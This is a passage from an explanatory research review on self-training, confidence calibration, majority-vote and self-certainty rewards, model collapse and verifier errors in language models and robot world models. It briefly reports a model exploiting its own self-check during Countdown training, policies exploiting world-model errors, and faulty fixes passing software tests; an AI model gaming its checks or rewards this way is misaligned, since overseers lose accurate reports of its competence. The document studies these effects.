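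WorldFailBench tests whether world models predict when a policy will stop working. Zhang and colleagues moved, rotated or resized an object in small steps in RoboTwin and looked for pairs of neighbouring settings where a policy's success rate differed by at least 30 percentage points. They fixed a set of 60 pairs, measured them again with fresh runs, and then ran the same policies in seven world models. In 400 of the 420 comparisons (95.2%), the world model understated the size of the change.

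In one pair, turning a bottle by a further 20 degrees cut a policy's success rate from 100% to 0%. Four of the world models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change and two predicted a fall of 20 percentage points. The 95.2% rate of understatement applies only to pairs that the researchers chose for their large changes, where a model has little room to overshoot, and not to changes in general. But large changes are the ones that an engineer testing for robustness most needs to find.

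The world models also often ranked policies incorrectly. For each of 20 RoboTwin tasks, Zhang and colleagues measured the correlation between five policies' imagined and simulator success rates, then averaged the results across tasks. The best world model reached 0.60, five others fell between −0.08 and 0.26, and DreamDojo scored −0.31, so it tended to rate worse policies higher. Running the simulator a second time gave 0.94, so random variation explains little of the world models' disagreement with the simulator.

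### Where imagined tests have worked

Quevedo, Liang and Yang found that their world model preserved rankings even when its estimates of success rates were far off. They added increasing amounts of random noise to OpenVLA's movements in LIBERO. The three noisy versions succeeded 9%, 6% and 0% of the time, but the world model's estimates were 50%, 28% and 12%. The world model also correctly ranked four sets of tasks by how often the original policy completed them, but its estimates were too low. On the easiest set, it estimated 69% when the actual rate was 91%.

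The world model's ranking of policies matched the real ranking within each experiment, but not between experiments. Averaged over the four sets, the original policy's real success rate was about 67% and its imagined rate about 42%. The least noisy of the altered versions had a higher imagined rate, 50%, but a real rate of only 9%. The uncertainty is large, at about 15 points for the noisy version's imagined rate. The original policy had helped to produce the world model's training data and the noisy versions had not, which may explain why the imagined rate was too low for the original and too high for the noisy version.

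Quevedo, Sharma and colleagues (2026) later extended the work to policies for real robots, taking only the first camera image from the robot. In *WorldGym*, imagined and real success rates had a correlation of 0.78, and the policies' rankings stayed consistent.

The strongest favourable result also comes from real robots. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a world model called HF-WM on six general-purpose policies. Each policy had made 90 real attempts under matched conditions, for 540 in total. HF-WM generated a video of each attempt from its first image and recorded movements, and GPT-5 judged the videos. The correlation between imagined and real success rates was 0.983, and the only ranking error was a predicted tie between two policies whose real results differed by one success.

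HF-WM's estimates were also accurate in level, with an average error of 2.41 percentage points, which shows that inflation is not inevitable. Like DreamTrue, HF-WM had extra training on altered movements, from which it learned more about failure. Tu and colleagues also found that six other world models reproduced failed attempts less accurately than successful ones, though the two groups of recordings came from different sources.

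The correlation is based on six pairs of success rates, not 540, and a standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.84 to nearly 1. The replayed movements may also have made the task easier. If a robot misses an object and reaches for it again, the second reach is a clue that the first failed. In WorldFailBench, the policies had to react to generated images instead, which may explain part of the difference between the two results.

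### Which decisions need the level

A correct ranking is enough to choose which saved version of a policy to keep, which few of twenty candidates to test on a real robot, or which movement to make next. Tu and colleagues had a policy propose four possible movements at each step and used HF-WM, together with a separate scoring model, to select one. The success rate on 90 simulated tasks rose from 27.8% to 30.0%. Even for these uses, comparing a policy trained inside the world model with one trained elsewhere can mislead, because the first may have learned to exploit the model's errors.

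Engineers also need accurate differences between success rates to decide whether an improvement is worth making. A constant overestimate doesn't change these differences, but an error that halves them would make a 20-point improvement look like a 10-point one. Robustness tests need accurate differences too, because a world model that understates every change in success rate will make a fragile policy look dependable.

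The success rate itself matters when engineers decide whether to release a policy, tell a customer how often it will work, or set the point at which the robot should call a person. It also matters whenever the robot reports that rate as its own chance of success. For these purposes, engineers need real attempts by the same policy, which they can pair with imagined ones to estimate and correct the world model's error.

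## What training on its own answers does to a model's confidence

A language model can generate its own experience without a world model. In self-training, developers fine-tune the model on its own answers, adjusting its weights to make those answers more probable. The updated model then answers the questions again for the next round. This loop can make the model more confident in its answers without making more of them correct.

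### Pseudo-labels and confirmation bias

Image-recognition researchers met this problem before today's language models existed. They had few labelled photographs and many unlabelled ones, so they trained a network on the labelled ones, had it guess labels for the rest, and trained it further on those guesses, called pseudo-labels. In *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) studied what happens when pseudo-labels are wrong. The network fits its own mistakes, grows more confident in them and becomes harder to correct, an effect researchers call confirmation bias.

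The main test used small photographs in ten categories. The plain method misclassified 11.4% of the validation images when it had 4,000 labelled images and 52.4% when it had 500. The network also became much more certain of its wrong answers as training went on, partly because the training objective included a term that favours putting all the probability on one category.

Two changes together cut the error with 500 labels to 13.7%. The first blends pairs of images and their labels, which gives the network less clear-cut targets. The second puts at least 16 correctly labelled images into every batch of 100, up from about one. Either change alone left the error above 30%.

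### Five rounds without a correct answer

Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, used no real labels. They had Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, write short answers to 3,000 general-knowledge questions, then fine-tuned it on whatever it had written. They did this for five rounds and repeated the experiment with three random seeds. The researchers gave every version of the model the same 600 multiple-choice questions and measured its confidence as the probability it gave the option it chose.

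The starting model was right 57.3% of the time, with an average confidence of 96.3%. Its confidence had little room to rise, and anything that lowered it would have looked like an improvement. The researchers therefore calibrated the model first. They divided its score z for each option by a number T, the temperature, before converting the scores to probabilities:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. The best value was about 10.5, which turns odds of a million to one into roughly 3.7 to one. The final model used the same temperature, so any new gap between confidence and accuracy had to come from self-training.

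| | Start | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 57.3% | 56.7% |
| Average confidence minus accuracy | about 0 | +4.9 points |
| AUROC | 0.711 | 0.704 |
| Accuracy on the most confident fifth of questions | 86.7% | 80.0% |

Sumit and colleagues separate the overall level of confidence, which a single change of temperature can correct, from discrimination, which is how well confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. Self-training mostly shifted the level. The AUROC, which gives every pair of questions equal weight, barely moved, but the ranking got worse among the most confident answers. A user who accepted only the most confident fifth would have received about 13 wrong answers per 100 before self-training and 20 after. That fifth is only 120 questions, but a related measure that gives extra weight to the most confident answers also fell in all three runs, by more than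 chance would explain.

### Why exact samples should change nothing

It may seem obvious that a model becomes surer of an answer by training on it. But suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and gives Canberra a probability of 0.7 and Sydney 0.3. Training on "Canberra" raises Canberra's score relative to Sydney's by an amount proportional to 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. Training on "Sydney" lowers it by an amount proportional to 0.7. The model writes "Canberra" 70% of the time, so the average push is

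0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0

The same holds for any number of answers. If ∇ stands for the gradient, the direction in which training moves the weights, then the average over the model's own answers y is

Σ p(y) × ∇ log p(y) = Σ ∇p(y) = ∇ Σ p(y) = ∇1 = 0

The probabilities a model assigns to its possible answers always add up to 1, so no change in the weights can raise all of them. Self-training on exact samples therefore has no built-in tendency to make the model more confident. This holds only for the average update from the current weights, and a real run still drifts randomly because it uses a limited number of samples.

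Sumit and colleagues' standard loop broke the condition in two ways, both common in practice. One was top-p sampling, which draws only from the most likely tokens (words or parts of words) that together reach 95% probability. If one token has a probability of 0.96, the model always writes it. Training on that token pushes the model's confidence up slightly, and the rare tokens that would push it back down are never sampled. The share of tokens forced in this way rose from 73% at the start to 90% after five rounds, because a more confident model has more tokens above the threshold.

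The loop also trained on each answer twice. Suppose the model happens to write "Sydney", and the first pass raises Sydney's probability from 30% to 40%. If the updated model answered again, it would write "Canberra" 60% of the time, and training on that answer would lower Sydney's probability. The second pass instead reuses "Sydney" and raises its probability further. Over many questions, these updates may not favour any particular answer, but they make the model more confident in whichever one it drew, much like the robots that invented their own grasp results.

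The researchers tested both explanations by measuring entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many tokens and low when it concentrates that probability on a few. The table shows the proportion of entropy the model kept from one round to the next, where 1 means no sharpening.

| | Top-p sampling | Exact sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Two passes over each answer | 0.795 | 0.856 |
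| One pass over each answer | 0.944 | 1.003 |

The sharpening disappeared when the researchers removed both causes, though they ran that version only once. Some of the benefit of a single pass came from training less. A run with the same number of training steps but half the answers, each used twice, kept 0.881.

The argument does not fully predict confidence on other questions. The version with flat entropy, meaning its generated text had become neither more nor less predictable, still ended up 7.3 points underconfident on the multiple-choice test.

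### Filtering the answers

Many developers keep only some of the model's answers. The same algebra shows what a fixed filter does. If P is the probability that an answer passes, the average push from the answers that pass is

Σ [p(y) / P] × ∇ log p(y) = ∇P / P = ∇ log P

where the sum runs over the passing answers. Training therefore raises the probability of passing. If every answer passes, P is 1 and the push is zero, as before. If the filter is an answer key, training makes correct answers more likely. If the filter keeps the answers the model was most confident in, training makes those more likely whether or not they are right.

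STaR checks the model's answers against an answer key. In *EpiCaR*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) ran three rounds of STaR on models with up to 8 billion parameters, and argue that it causes overconfidence because the model never trains on its failures. Their results are mixed. For Qwen-3-4B, the ECE rose from 0.093 to 0.273 on the kind of competition mathematics it had trained on, but fell from 0.364 to 0.099 on easier school problems. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the ECE hardly changed on either. An external check on the answers doesn't guarantee calibrated confidence, but these results don't show that it generally makes calibration worse.

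Sumit and colleagues tried the other kind of filter, keeping the half of the answers in which the model was most confident. The model ended up 4.6 points overconfident, compared with 0.3 points underconfident when they kept a random half. They ran the filtered version only once, but the direction of the error agrees with the algebra.

Research on model collapse offers more support for filtering by confidence. Collapse occurs when a model trained repeatedly on generated data loses rare content, produces a narrower range of outputs and eventually performs worse. According to Sumit and colleagues' review of that research, collapse is a danger when synthetic data replace real data, and developers can prevent it by accumulating both. One paper they cite proves that filtering by confidence also prevents collapse when a fixed base model scores several candidate answers. Another finds that selection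 can speed up collapse if the selected data are biased.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different outcomes and different judges. A fixed base model doesn't become more confident in its own errors from one round to the next, as the model in Sumit and colleagues' loop can. Avoiding collapse also doesn't ensure good calibration. Their standard loop replaced all its training answers every round, and after five rounds the model had lost almost no accuracy but had become overconfident.

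### Remedies that overshoot

Sumit and colleagues compared several remedies, running each three times. Accuracy stayed between 56% and 57% in all of them. The last two columns give the ECE with the original temperature and with a new one chosen without labels.

| Change to the loop | Confidence minus accuracy | AUROC | ECE, original temperature | ECE, new temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +4.9 points | 0.704 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
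| One pass over each answer | −1.7 | 0.727 | 0.091 | 0.080 |
| Skip tokens already above 90% | −1.9 | 0.714 | 0.092 | 0.088 |
| Reward for higher entropy | 0.0 | 0.715 | 0.080 | 0.083 |
| Less weight on confident tokens (focal loss) | −13.2 | 0.742 | 0.147 | 0.094 |
| Two exact samples per question | −6.9 | 0.742 | 0.112 | 0.089 |
| Correct answers for half the questions | −19.0 | 0.720 | 0.192 | 0.074 |

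The first three remedies kept confidence close to accuracy but did not clearly improve the ranking. The focal loss and the second sample improved the ranking but made the model underconfident. Sumit and colleagues suggest that training on tokens the model already predicts confidently sharpens its predictions, while shifting weight to tokens it is unsure of flattens them. With only three runs, they could not rule out that the focal loss helped mainly by weakening the training.

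Mixing correct answers into the training data overcorrected the most, leaving the model 19 points underconfident when measured from a calibrated start. Without the initial calibration, this would have looked like a success, because the raw calibration error fell by 0.072. Adding correct answers is therefore not enough by itself to produce an accurate competence estimate, and an agent this underconfident would hand over many jobs it could have done.

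After each round, entropy matching sets the new temperature so that the model's average entropy on the unlabelled test questions equals that of the calibrated starting model. For all but one of the variants tested, the resulting ECE was within 0.010 of the ECE from refitting the temperature on correct answers. The focal loss kept its advantage in ranking after this correction, with an AUROC of 0.750 against 0.699 for the standard loop. In a single run of an 8-billion-parameter model trained only on correct answers, entropy matching cut the ECE from 0.247 to 0.057.

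Calibrating the starting model still requires correct answers. The method also restores the original level of uncertainty, which is appropriate only while accuracy stays about the same. If self-training had reduced accuracy from 57% to 40%, a model returned to its original confidence would have been about 17 points overconfident, and the unlabelled questions would not have revealed it.

*Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (Hedna, Strich and colleagues, 2026) corrects a model's stated confidence using another of the model's own judgements. A frozen copy of the model estimates how likely an answer is to be true compared with several alternatives, and small updates move the working model's stated confidence towards that estimate. On four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, this reduced ECE by 56% to 78%, but AUROC fell on three of them.

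The results depended heavily on which judgement was used as the training target. When the target was agreement among ten answers, one model's ECE rose from 0.170 before training to 0.432. Agreement can mislead because a model can give the same wrong answer ten times. On a fifth model, the frozen copy's estimates were no better calibrated than the model's stated confidence, so the method had no better estimates to train on. Developers need some known correct answers to tell which of these cases applies to their model.

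### Revising answers over several rounds

A model can also try to improve by reviewing its answers, without any change to its weights. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Accuracy* with Llama 2 7B and an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Each model answered multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, wrote feedback on its answers and revised them over several rounds. In some versions, the model reasoned step by step first.

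Huang and colleagues report that calibration error rose over the rounds and that high-confidence answers became less accurate. But the DeepSeek model's error started high and stayed high, and step-by-step reasoning tended to reduce the error, especially for Llama 2. A fine-tuned version of Llama 2 was more accurate and better calibrated than the original. Its training data came from an earlier study of self-correction rather than from its own answers, so the experiment is mainly about revision.

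They also compared calibrating once before the revisions, once after them, and after every round. Calibrating once at the end gave the lowest error, as they write in the introduction and conclusion, but in the abstract they wrongly name calibration after every round as the most effective. For Llama 2, the other two orders left the error higher than revision without calibration.

Their explanation is that revision shifts a model's confidence and so undoes an earlier calibration. That explains why calibrating first did badly, and it fits with Sumit and colleagues' original temperature going out of date. It doesn't explain why calibrating after every round also did badly, since that procedure ends with a calibration too. The evidence comes from only two models and one test, so the safest conclusion is that developers should calibrate a model after its last change and then check the result.

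A model reviewing an answer may also be biased by knowing that the answer is its own. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed six models the same answers, labelled either as the model's own or as the user's. On average, the models were 16 to 27 points more confident in answers labelled as their own, depending on how the researchers asked. The researchers inserted every option in turn, right or wrong, so the models had not chosen these answers. For the largest model (70 billion parameters), the difference was 1.5 to 11 points. The models were not trained on their own answers, so this bias exists before any self-training loop can amplify it.

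### Larger models and hidden hints

*The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studies self-distillation in models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. One copy of the model sees a hint, such as a correct solution, and a second copy learns to match the first copy's predictions without seeing the hint. Like the model that imitated a stock trader with private information, the second copy learns the certainty without the knowledge that justified it.

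After this training, average stated confidence was close to 100% at every model size. In Zhang and colleagues' main results, the gap between confidence and accuracy narrowed in every case, although they write that the method widens it. On science questions, for example, Qwen3-8B's confidence rose from 90% to 97% while its accuracy rose from 31% to 49%, so the gap shrank from 59 points to 48.

The model's confidence became less useful for telling correct answers from incorrect ones. On a tool-use task, the chance that a correct answer had strictly higher confidence than an incorrect one fell from 40% to 9%, because the model now gave nearly every answer the same confidence.

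Whether a model saw the solution while writing its training answers seems to matter more than the fact that it wrote them. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on 800 of its own correct answers. Its accuracy on a set of competition problems fell from 55% to 20% when it had written those answers with the solution in view, but only to 51% when it had written them unaided. In a related test, answers written with the solution in view contained about 9 words such as "wait" and "perhaps", compared with 183 in unaided ones. Training on the guided answers taught the model to stop doubting itself even where doubt would have helped it find mistakes.

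Because hints have such a large effect, the results at 32 billion parameters are weak evidence about self-training without them. The evidence on that comes mainly from Sumit and colleagues' 1.7-billion-parameter model. They repeated the temperature finding at 8 billion parameters, but not the full comparison of remedies. They also measured confidence from the letter of a multiple-choice option, and caution that it may behave differently in open-ended answers. An agent that spends an hour repairing a program doesn't choose a letter, and its confidence may depend on hundreds of earlier steps.

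## When a model awards its own rewards

Unlike plain self-training, reinforcement learning scores a model's answers first, then makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The most reliable form, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, uses a program to compare each answer with an answer key or run it against tests. Answer keys are expensive and get harder to write as models approach expert level, so some developers let the model score its own answers. A reward computed only from the model's own outputs is called an intrinsic reward. Its average during training is easy to mistake for a success rate.

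### Self-judging, voting and certainty

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, had Llama 2 70B write responses and then prompted the same model to grade them. They trained it to favour the responses it had graded higher, and did this for three rounds. The model got better at both following instructions and grading. The final version beat Claude 2, Gemini Pro and an early GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a leaderboard on which another language model compares responses. The leaderboard was needed because the model's own grades could have risen through more lenient grading rather than better responses.

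For questions with a short final answer, *TTRL* (2025) replaces the grade with a vote. The model answers each question many times, and each response y earns

r(y) = 1 if y gives the most frequent answer, and 0 otherwise

TTRL stands for test-time reinforcement learning, so called because the model trains on the test questions without seeing the correct answers. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) uses the same reward for longer training. According to the paper, the method should work as long as the majority vote is more accurate than a single answer.

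Certainty rewards need no vote. The table gives three common ones for a response of L tokens.

| Reward | Formula |
|---|---|
| Probability | p₁ × p₂ × … × p_L |
| Low entropy | −(H₁ + H₂ + … + H_L) / L |
| Self-certainty | (D₁ + D₂ + … + D_L) / L |

Here p is the probability the model gave to the token it wrote, H is the entropy of its predictions at that point, and D measures how far those predictions are from giving every token equal probability. None of these formulas includes the correct answer.

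The average vote reward is the share of responses that agree with the winning answer, and it is too high from the start. Suppose a model gives each of two answers half the time. With eight responses per question, its average reward is about 64%, because whichever answer comes up more often by chance becomes the winner. This is a small case of the optimizer's curse, and the average would be the same even if both answers were wrong.

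### The sharpening theorem

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out what happens when training rewards agreement again and again. In each round, the model maximizes

average reward − β × (distance from the previous model)

The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and β sets how strongly training penalizes it. The best possible update is

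new p(y) = p(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Responses that match the majority have a reward of 1 and all others have 0, so each round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). With β = 1, the factor is about 2.72. An answer that starts at 40% goes to 64%, then 83%, then 93%. Whether the answer is right plays no part in the calculation.

The theorem states that the model eventually puts all its probability on its initial majority answer. It assumes that the same answer wins every vote, that every update makes that answer more probable, and that training measures the distance from the latest model. If training always measured it from the original model, the probability of the answer in the example would stop rising at 64%, or above 99.9% with β = 0.1.

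Real training takes one small step per round, which covers only part of the idealized update. For one mathematics problem, the idealized update with β = 1 would have raised the majority answer's share from 12.7% to 28% in the first step, while the real update raised it to 15.5%. Training still reached the same result over many steps. On the four problems that He and colleagues tracked with 1,024 responses each, the majority answer's share started between 7% and 15% and was above 98% after 50 steps.

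Sharpening can improve performance. Suppose a model's most frequent answer is right on 70 of 100 problems, but only 55% of its individual responses are right. If sharpening made the model always give its most frequent answer, its accuracy would rise to 70%. The vote reward would rise to 100%, so an engineer who read it as a success rate would overestimate the model's accuracy by 30 percentage points.

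*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) had already derived a similar result, in which the most likely answer's probability converges to 1 and training rewards the error if that answer is wrong. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates votes that go wrong by chance from those in which the model's most probable answer is wrong. More samples help only with the first kind. If a model chooses between two answers and picks the right one 55% of the time, a vote of three is right 57% of the time and a vote of 1,001 about 99.9% of the time. If it picks the right one 45% of the time, a vote of 1,001 is almost certain to be wrong.

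### Rising reward, falling accuracy

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, training on votes matched or beat training on correct answers on three sets of competition problems. Then accuracy fell while the vote reward kept rising. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) report that in one such run, the share of correct rewards dropped from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps.

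Tuning delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. The researchers varied four settings across five intrinsic rewards, and nearly every combination eventually got worse. When they used all the changes that had helped together, the model still collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or about four passes through the problems.

The rewards failed in different ways. The probability reward made responses too short because it multiplies token probabilities, which penalizes length. Ten tokens at 90% each give a product of 0.35, while a hundred at 95% each give 0.006. Low-entropy rewards produced repetitive text because repeating a phrase adds predictable tokens that lower the average entropy. Majority voting and self-certainty declined more gradually. Engineers who watch for only one symptom, such as shrinking responses, could miss another.

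To see whether training corrects mistakes, the researchers trained a separate copy of the model on each of 25 problems with a low-entropy reward. In 22 cases, the model's top answer stayed right or stayed wrong and only its confidence grew. In two of the other three, the answer changed from wrong to right, and in the third it changed from right to wrong.

Results for other models are similar or worse. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained models on 1,024 mathematics or science problems. Voting helped only models that already had extensive mathematical training. Qwen2.5-3B improved on science at first but collapsed after 500 steps as it converged on a single output. Self-certainty led to collapse in every setting, including when training ran longer than the single pass in which He and colleagues had found it fairly stable.

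In experiments by Rahman and colleagues, a model's earlier training had a large effect on whether it gained from learning from its own votes. A small Llama model gained after they had trained it on worked reasoning, and gained more if it had also been trained on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. Training it on final solutions without the reasoning did not help.

He and colleagues suggest testing for that prior knowledge by measuring how long a model takes to collapse. Across seven models, those that took longer to collapse also gained more from ordinary training with correct answers. They say the test needs no correct answers, but they define collapse as the step at which fewer than 1% of rewards are correct, and checking that requires an answer key.

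Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *From the Inside Out*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, using either votes or correct answers. Agreement rose much faster with votes, and accuracy levelled off soon after agreement reached its maximum. Voting raised accuracy from 7.5% to 22.1%, compared with 62.7% for training on the correct answers. The 62.7% is an upper limit because that model had trained on the answers to its test.

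### Why more problems make collapse likelier

The sharpening theorem treats each problem separately, so it can't explain why the number of problems matters. He et al. found that training on 32 or 128 problems was stable over 600 steps, while training on 512 or more led to collapse. They think a small set changes the model only locally, and they measured that training on 512 problems moved the model about twice as far from the original as training on 32.

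Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, proposes a more detailed mechanism. Some changes to a network affect one problem, while others, such as a general preference for a certain number, affect the answers to all of them. Take problems with two possible answers and votes of three. If the model gives an answer with probability p, the average push towards that answer is

p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

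which is positive above 50% and negative below. With N problems, each problem's own parameters receive 1/N of the training signal, but a shared parameter receives the signal from all N. While the model is undecided, with p between about 21% and 79%, a small shared bias tends to grow. It stops growing once the model has made up its mind on the individual problems. More problems make that take longer, so the bias has more time to change answers. Collapse becomes likely above a critical number of problems:

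N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ²G)

Here δ is the size of the initial random bias, λ is the strength of the shared influence, and G is larger when the model starts out less confident.

In one set of simulations, the critical number was about 536. Above it, the vote reward rose to 100% and accuracy fell to chance, because the model gave the same answer to every problem. Doubling the shared influence cut the critical number to a little under a quarter of its previous value.

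Ding then trained a small Transformer, the type of network behind language models, to compare sums of digits. One version was built so that no change could push all its answers the same way, and it never collapsed. Adding such a shared influence brought the collapse back. These results are good evidence for the mechanism in a small network. But measurements taken before training correctly predicted whether collapse was more likely than not in only 71% of cases, and they usually underestimated the risk. One network that should have been safe according to the theory collapsed in 17 of 42 runs.

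Rewarding a model for varying its answers across problems is an obvious safeguard, but varied answers don't prove that the model is still solving the problems. In the Transformer, this reward stopped the model from giving every problem the same answer, but accuracy still fell to chance. The answers were balanced and confident, but they followed a pattern unrelated to the task.

### Wrong labels, mostly right rewards

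Despite these collapses, voting often recovers much of the gain from training with correct answers, partly because a wrong vote can still produce mostly correct rewards. According to TTRL figures cited by Gupta and Joshi, only 37% of the majority answers were right at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were correct.

Suppose the correct answer is 12, and a model's eight responses are 15, 15, 9, 10, 18, 20, 24 and 30. The vote picks 15, so the two responses of 15 are wrongly rewarded. The other six correctly get a reward of zero, so 75% of the rewards are right. Most of the rewards are right because the model's wrong answers differ from each other, and sharpening removes that variation. If training sharpens the model until seven of the eight responses are 15, only one reward in eight is right.

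Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) give a further reason in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. Developers usually train on a batch of many problems and apply a single combined update. Wilson et al. measured that a problem's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's response to it. A wrong vote therefore matters little unless the wrong votes on many problems push the model the same way. Over B problems, the sum of unrelated errors grows in proportion to √B, while the part of the update that the problems share grows in proportion to B. Going from 100 problems to 10,000 multiplies the errors by 10 and the shared part by 100.

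On five models with up to 8 billion parameters, the average update from votes pointed in the same direction as the average update from correct answers, within measurement error. The researchers then deliberately corrupted correct rewards and measured the cosine between the resulting update and the proper one, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Flipping 20% of the rewards at random left the cosine at about 1. Flipping 20% according to response length cut it to 0.29, and flipping 31% this way made the update point slightly in the wrong direction.

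Voting on some problems can therefore correct some mistakes on others. Of 134 hard test problems not used in training, 66 had a wrong majority answer at the start. After 20 training steps, 13 of those 66 had a correct one, about three times as many as chance differences between samples would produce. Sharpening the answers to each problem separately could not do this. Wilson and colleagues also point to TTRL, which raised the accuracy of a 64-response vote on a standard mathematics test from 66.4% to 85.2%. The model in that experiment may have seen the test before. Gupta and Joshi report that, given the first 60% of each problem, it could reconstruct more than half of the test, compared with under 4% for a Llama model.

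These findings are consistent with the collapses, which usually take hundreds of steps. Wilson and colleagues trained for about 20 and do not claim that the two kinds of training end in the same place. Over the nine steps they examined most closely, the errors built up slightly faster than unrelated errors would, which is the kind of small shared bias that grows in Ding's model. On the full test, training on correct answers raised the accuracy of the 64-response vote from 74.7% to 84.5%, compared with 77.2% for training on votes.

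### Better performance, worse reading

Even in this favourable experiment, the vote reward became a worse estimate of accuracy as the model improved. It overestimated accuracy by 9 points at the start and by 15 points after 20 steps. When the researchers trained the model on correct answers and computed the vote reward only for comparison, the gap stayed at 9 to 10 points, so it was training on the vote reward that made the estimate worse.

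He and colleagues produced a more extreme case. They picked 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was almost always wrong, then trained it on its own majority votes. After 100 steps, none of the majority votes matched the correct answer, yet the model's answers had become more consistent with one another. Its scores on two other sets of competition problems still improved, so the training was useful even though its reward was worthless as an estimate of the model's competence on the training problems.

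Intrinsic rewards have worked best on small problem sets. With 40 competition problems, He and colleagues saw both the vote reward and the true accuracy rise and then level off, and performance also improved on a second competition. An engineer could reasonably use this method to adapt a model to a narrow task if someone checks the result against known answers. Average accuracy can also hide losses. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which three models together lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and gained it for 0.7%, while average accuracy held steady or rose.

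A mathematical guarantee for self-rewarding needs the same care. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, analyse a model that rewards each response with the logarithm of its own probability. They bound the share of questions on which the final model gives its most likely response a probability of 1 − δ or less. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the bound is proportional to

(1 / (γδ√n)) × [ 1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T − 1)/2) ]

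Here n is the number of training examples per round and T is the number of rounds. The starting value κ₀ is the average of 1/p, where p is the probability of the model's most likely response, so κ₀ is 20 if p is always 5%. The constant c is the lowest value p ever takes, and γ is the smallest gap, on a logarithmic scale, between the probabilities of the most likely and second most likely responses. The term with κ₀ shrinks quickly as T grows, so even a model that starts with a very low p ends up putting most of its probability on one response after enough rounds.

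The proof assumes that c and γ stay above zero and that the model is flexible enough to represent the ideal update. It does not depend on whether the model's answers are correct, so a model that answers "Sydney" with 99% probability when asked for the capital of Australia counts as a success. Fu and colleagues describe the result as overcoming a poor starting point, but it guarantees only high confidence, which the sharpening theorem shows a model can reach in a wrong answer.

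### Verdicts from outside the model

Some methods try to make agreement harder to achieve. *Co-rewarding* (2025) has the model answer a question and a rephrased version of it, and rewards agreement between the two answers. In tests on three models, the accuracy of plain voting fell sharply during training, while that of this method's votes held steady. But a model with a misconception may give the same wrong answer to both versions. Gupta and Joshi conclude that such stabilizers delay collapse but cannot correct a systematically wrong consensus.

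An external verifier removes the circularity because its verdict does not depend on the probability the model assigns to an answer. A test suite runs the program, and a proof checker such as Lean checks each step of a proof. Training still multiplies the odds of rewarded answers, but a rare correct answer can now become the most likely one. With β = 1 and a perfect verifier, a correct answer that starts at 5% rises to 13%, 28% and 51% in three idealized rounds. In a vote, it would lose to any more common wrong answer. The model must still produce the correct answer at least occasionally, or there is nothing to reward.

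Only some answers need an outside check. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which Lean checked the majority answer before the model could learn from it. One of the three models averaged 35.4% over nine tests, compared with 35.6% when trained on correct answers. In another study, providing correct answers for 20% of the problems prevented collapse if the researchers chose those problems carefully, but not if they chose them at random.

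A model can also do the checking itself when checking is much easier than solving. He and colleagues tested this on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, by having the model judge whether its own arithmetic hit the target. Around step 200, the model began to exploit its own checking and its judgments became less accurate. Their accuracy then recovered, and the true success rate kept rising. But the accuracy settled only somewhere above 50%, so the self-check was useful for training but a poor measure of success.

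### Errors that verifiers make

External verifiers also make mistakes, which distort both training and the competence estimate. Accepting wrong answers raises the average reward, as when a world model shows some failed grasps as successes, and rejecting right answers lowers it. Gupta and Joshi report error rates for two verifiers on the same mathematics test. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model acting as judge rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. The table shows the average reward that would result from each verifier.

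| True success rate | Rule-based checker | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18% | 44% |
| 50% | 45% | 59% |
| 80% | 72% | 74% |

The rule-based checker always scores models slightly too low. The judge more than doubles the weak model's score and underrates the strong model, so a large improvement looks modest.

A verifier's errors depend on what it checks. Rule-based checkers often reject a right answer in an unexpected form, such as 0.5 instead of 1/2. In one audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct. Software tests tend to accept wrong answers instead, because a faulty program can pass if no test covers the fault. For 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, a program that searched for such cases found a known-incorrect fix that passed the tests. Lean certifies that a proof establishes a formal statement, but someone still has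 to check that the statement expresses the intended problem. One system translated answers into Lean before proving them, and 84.5% of the answers it accepted were correct.

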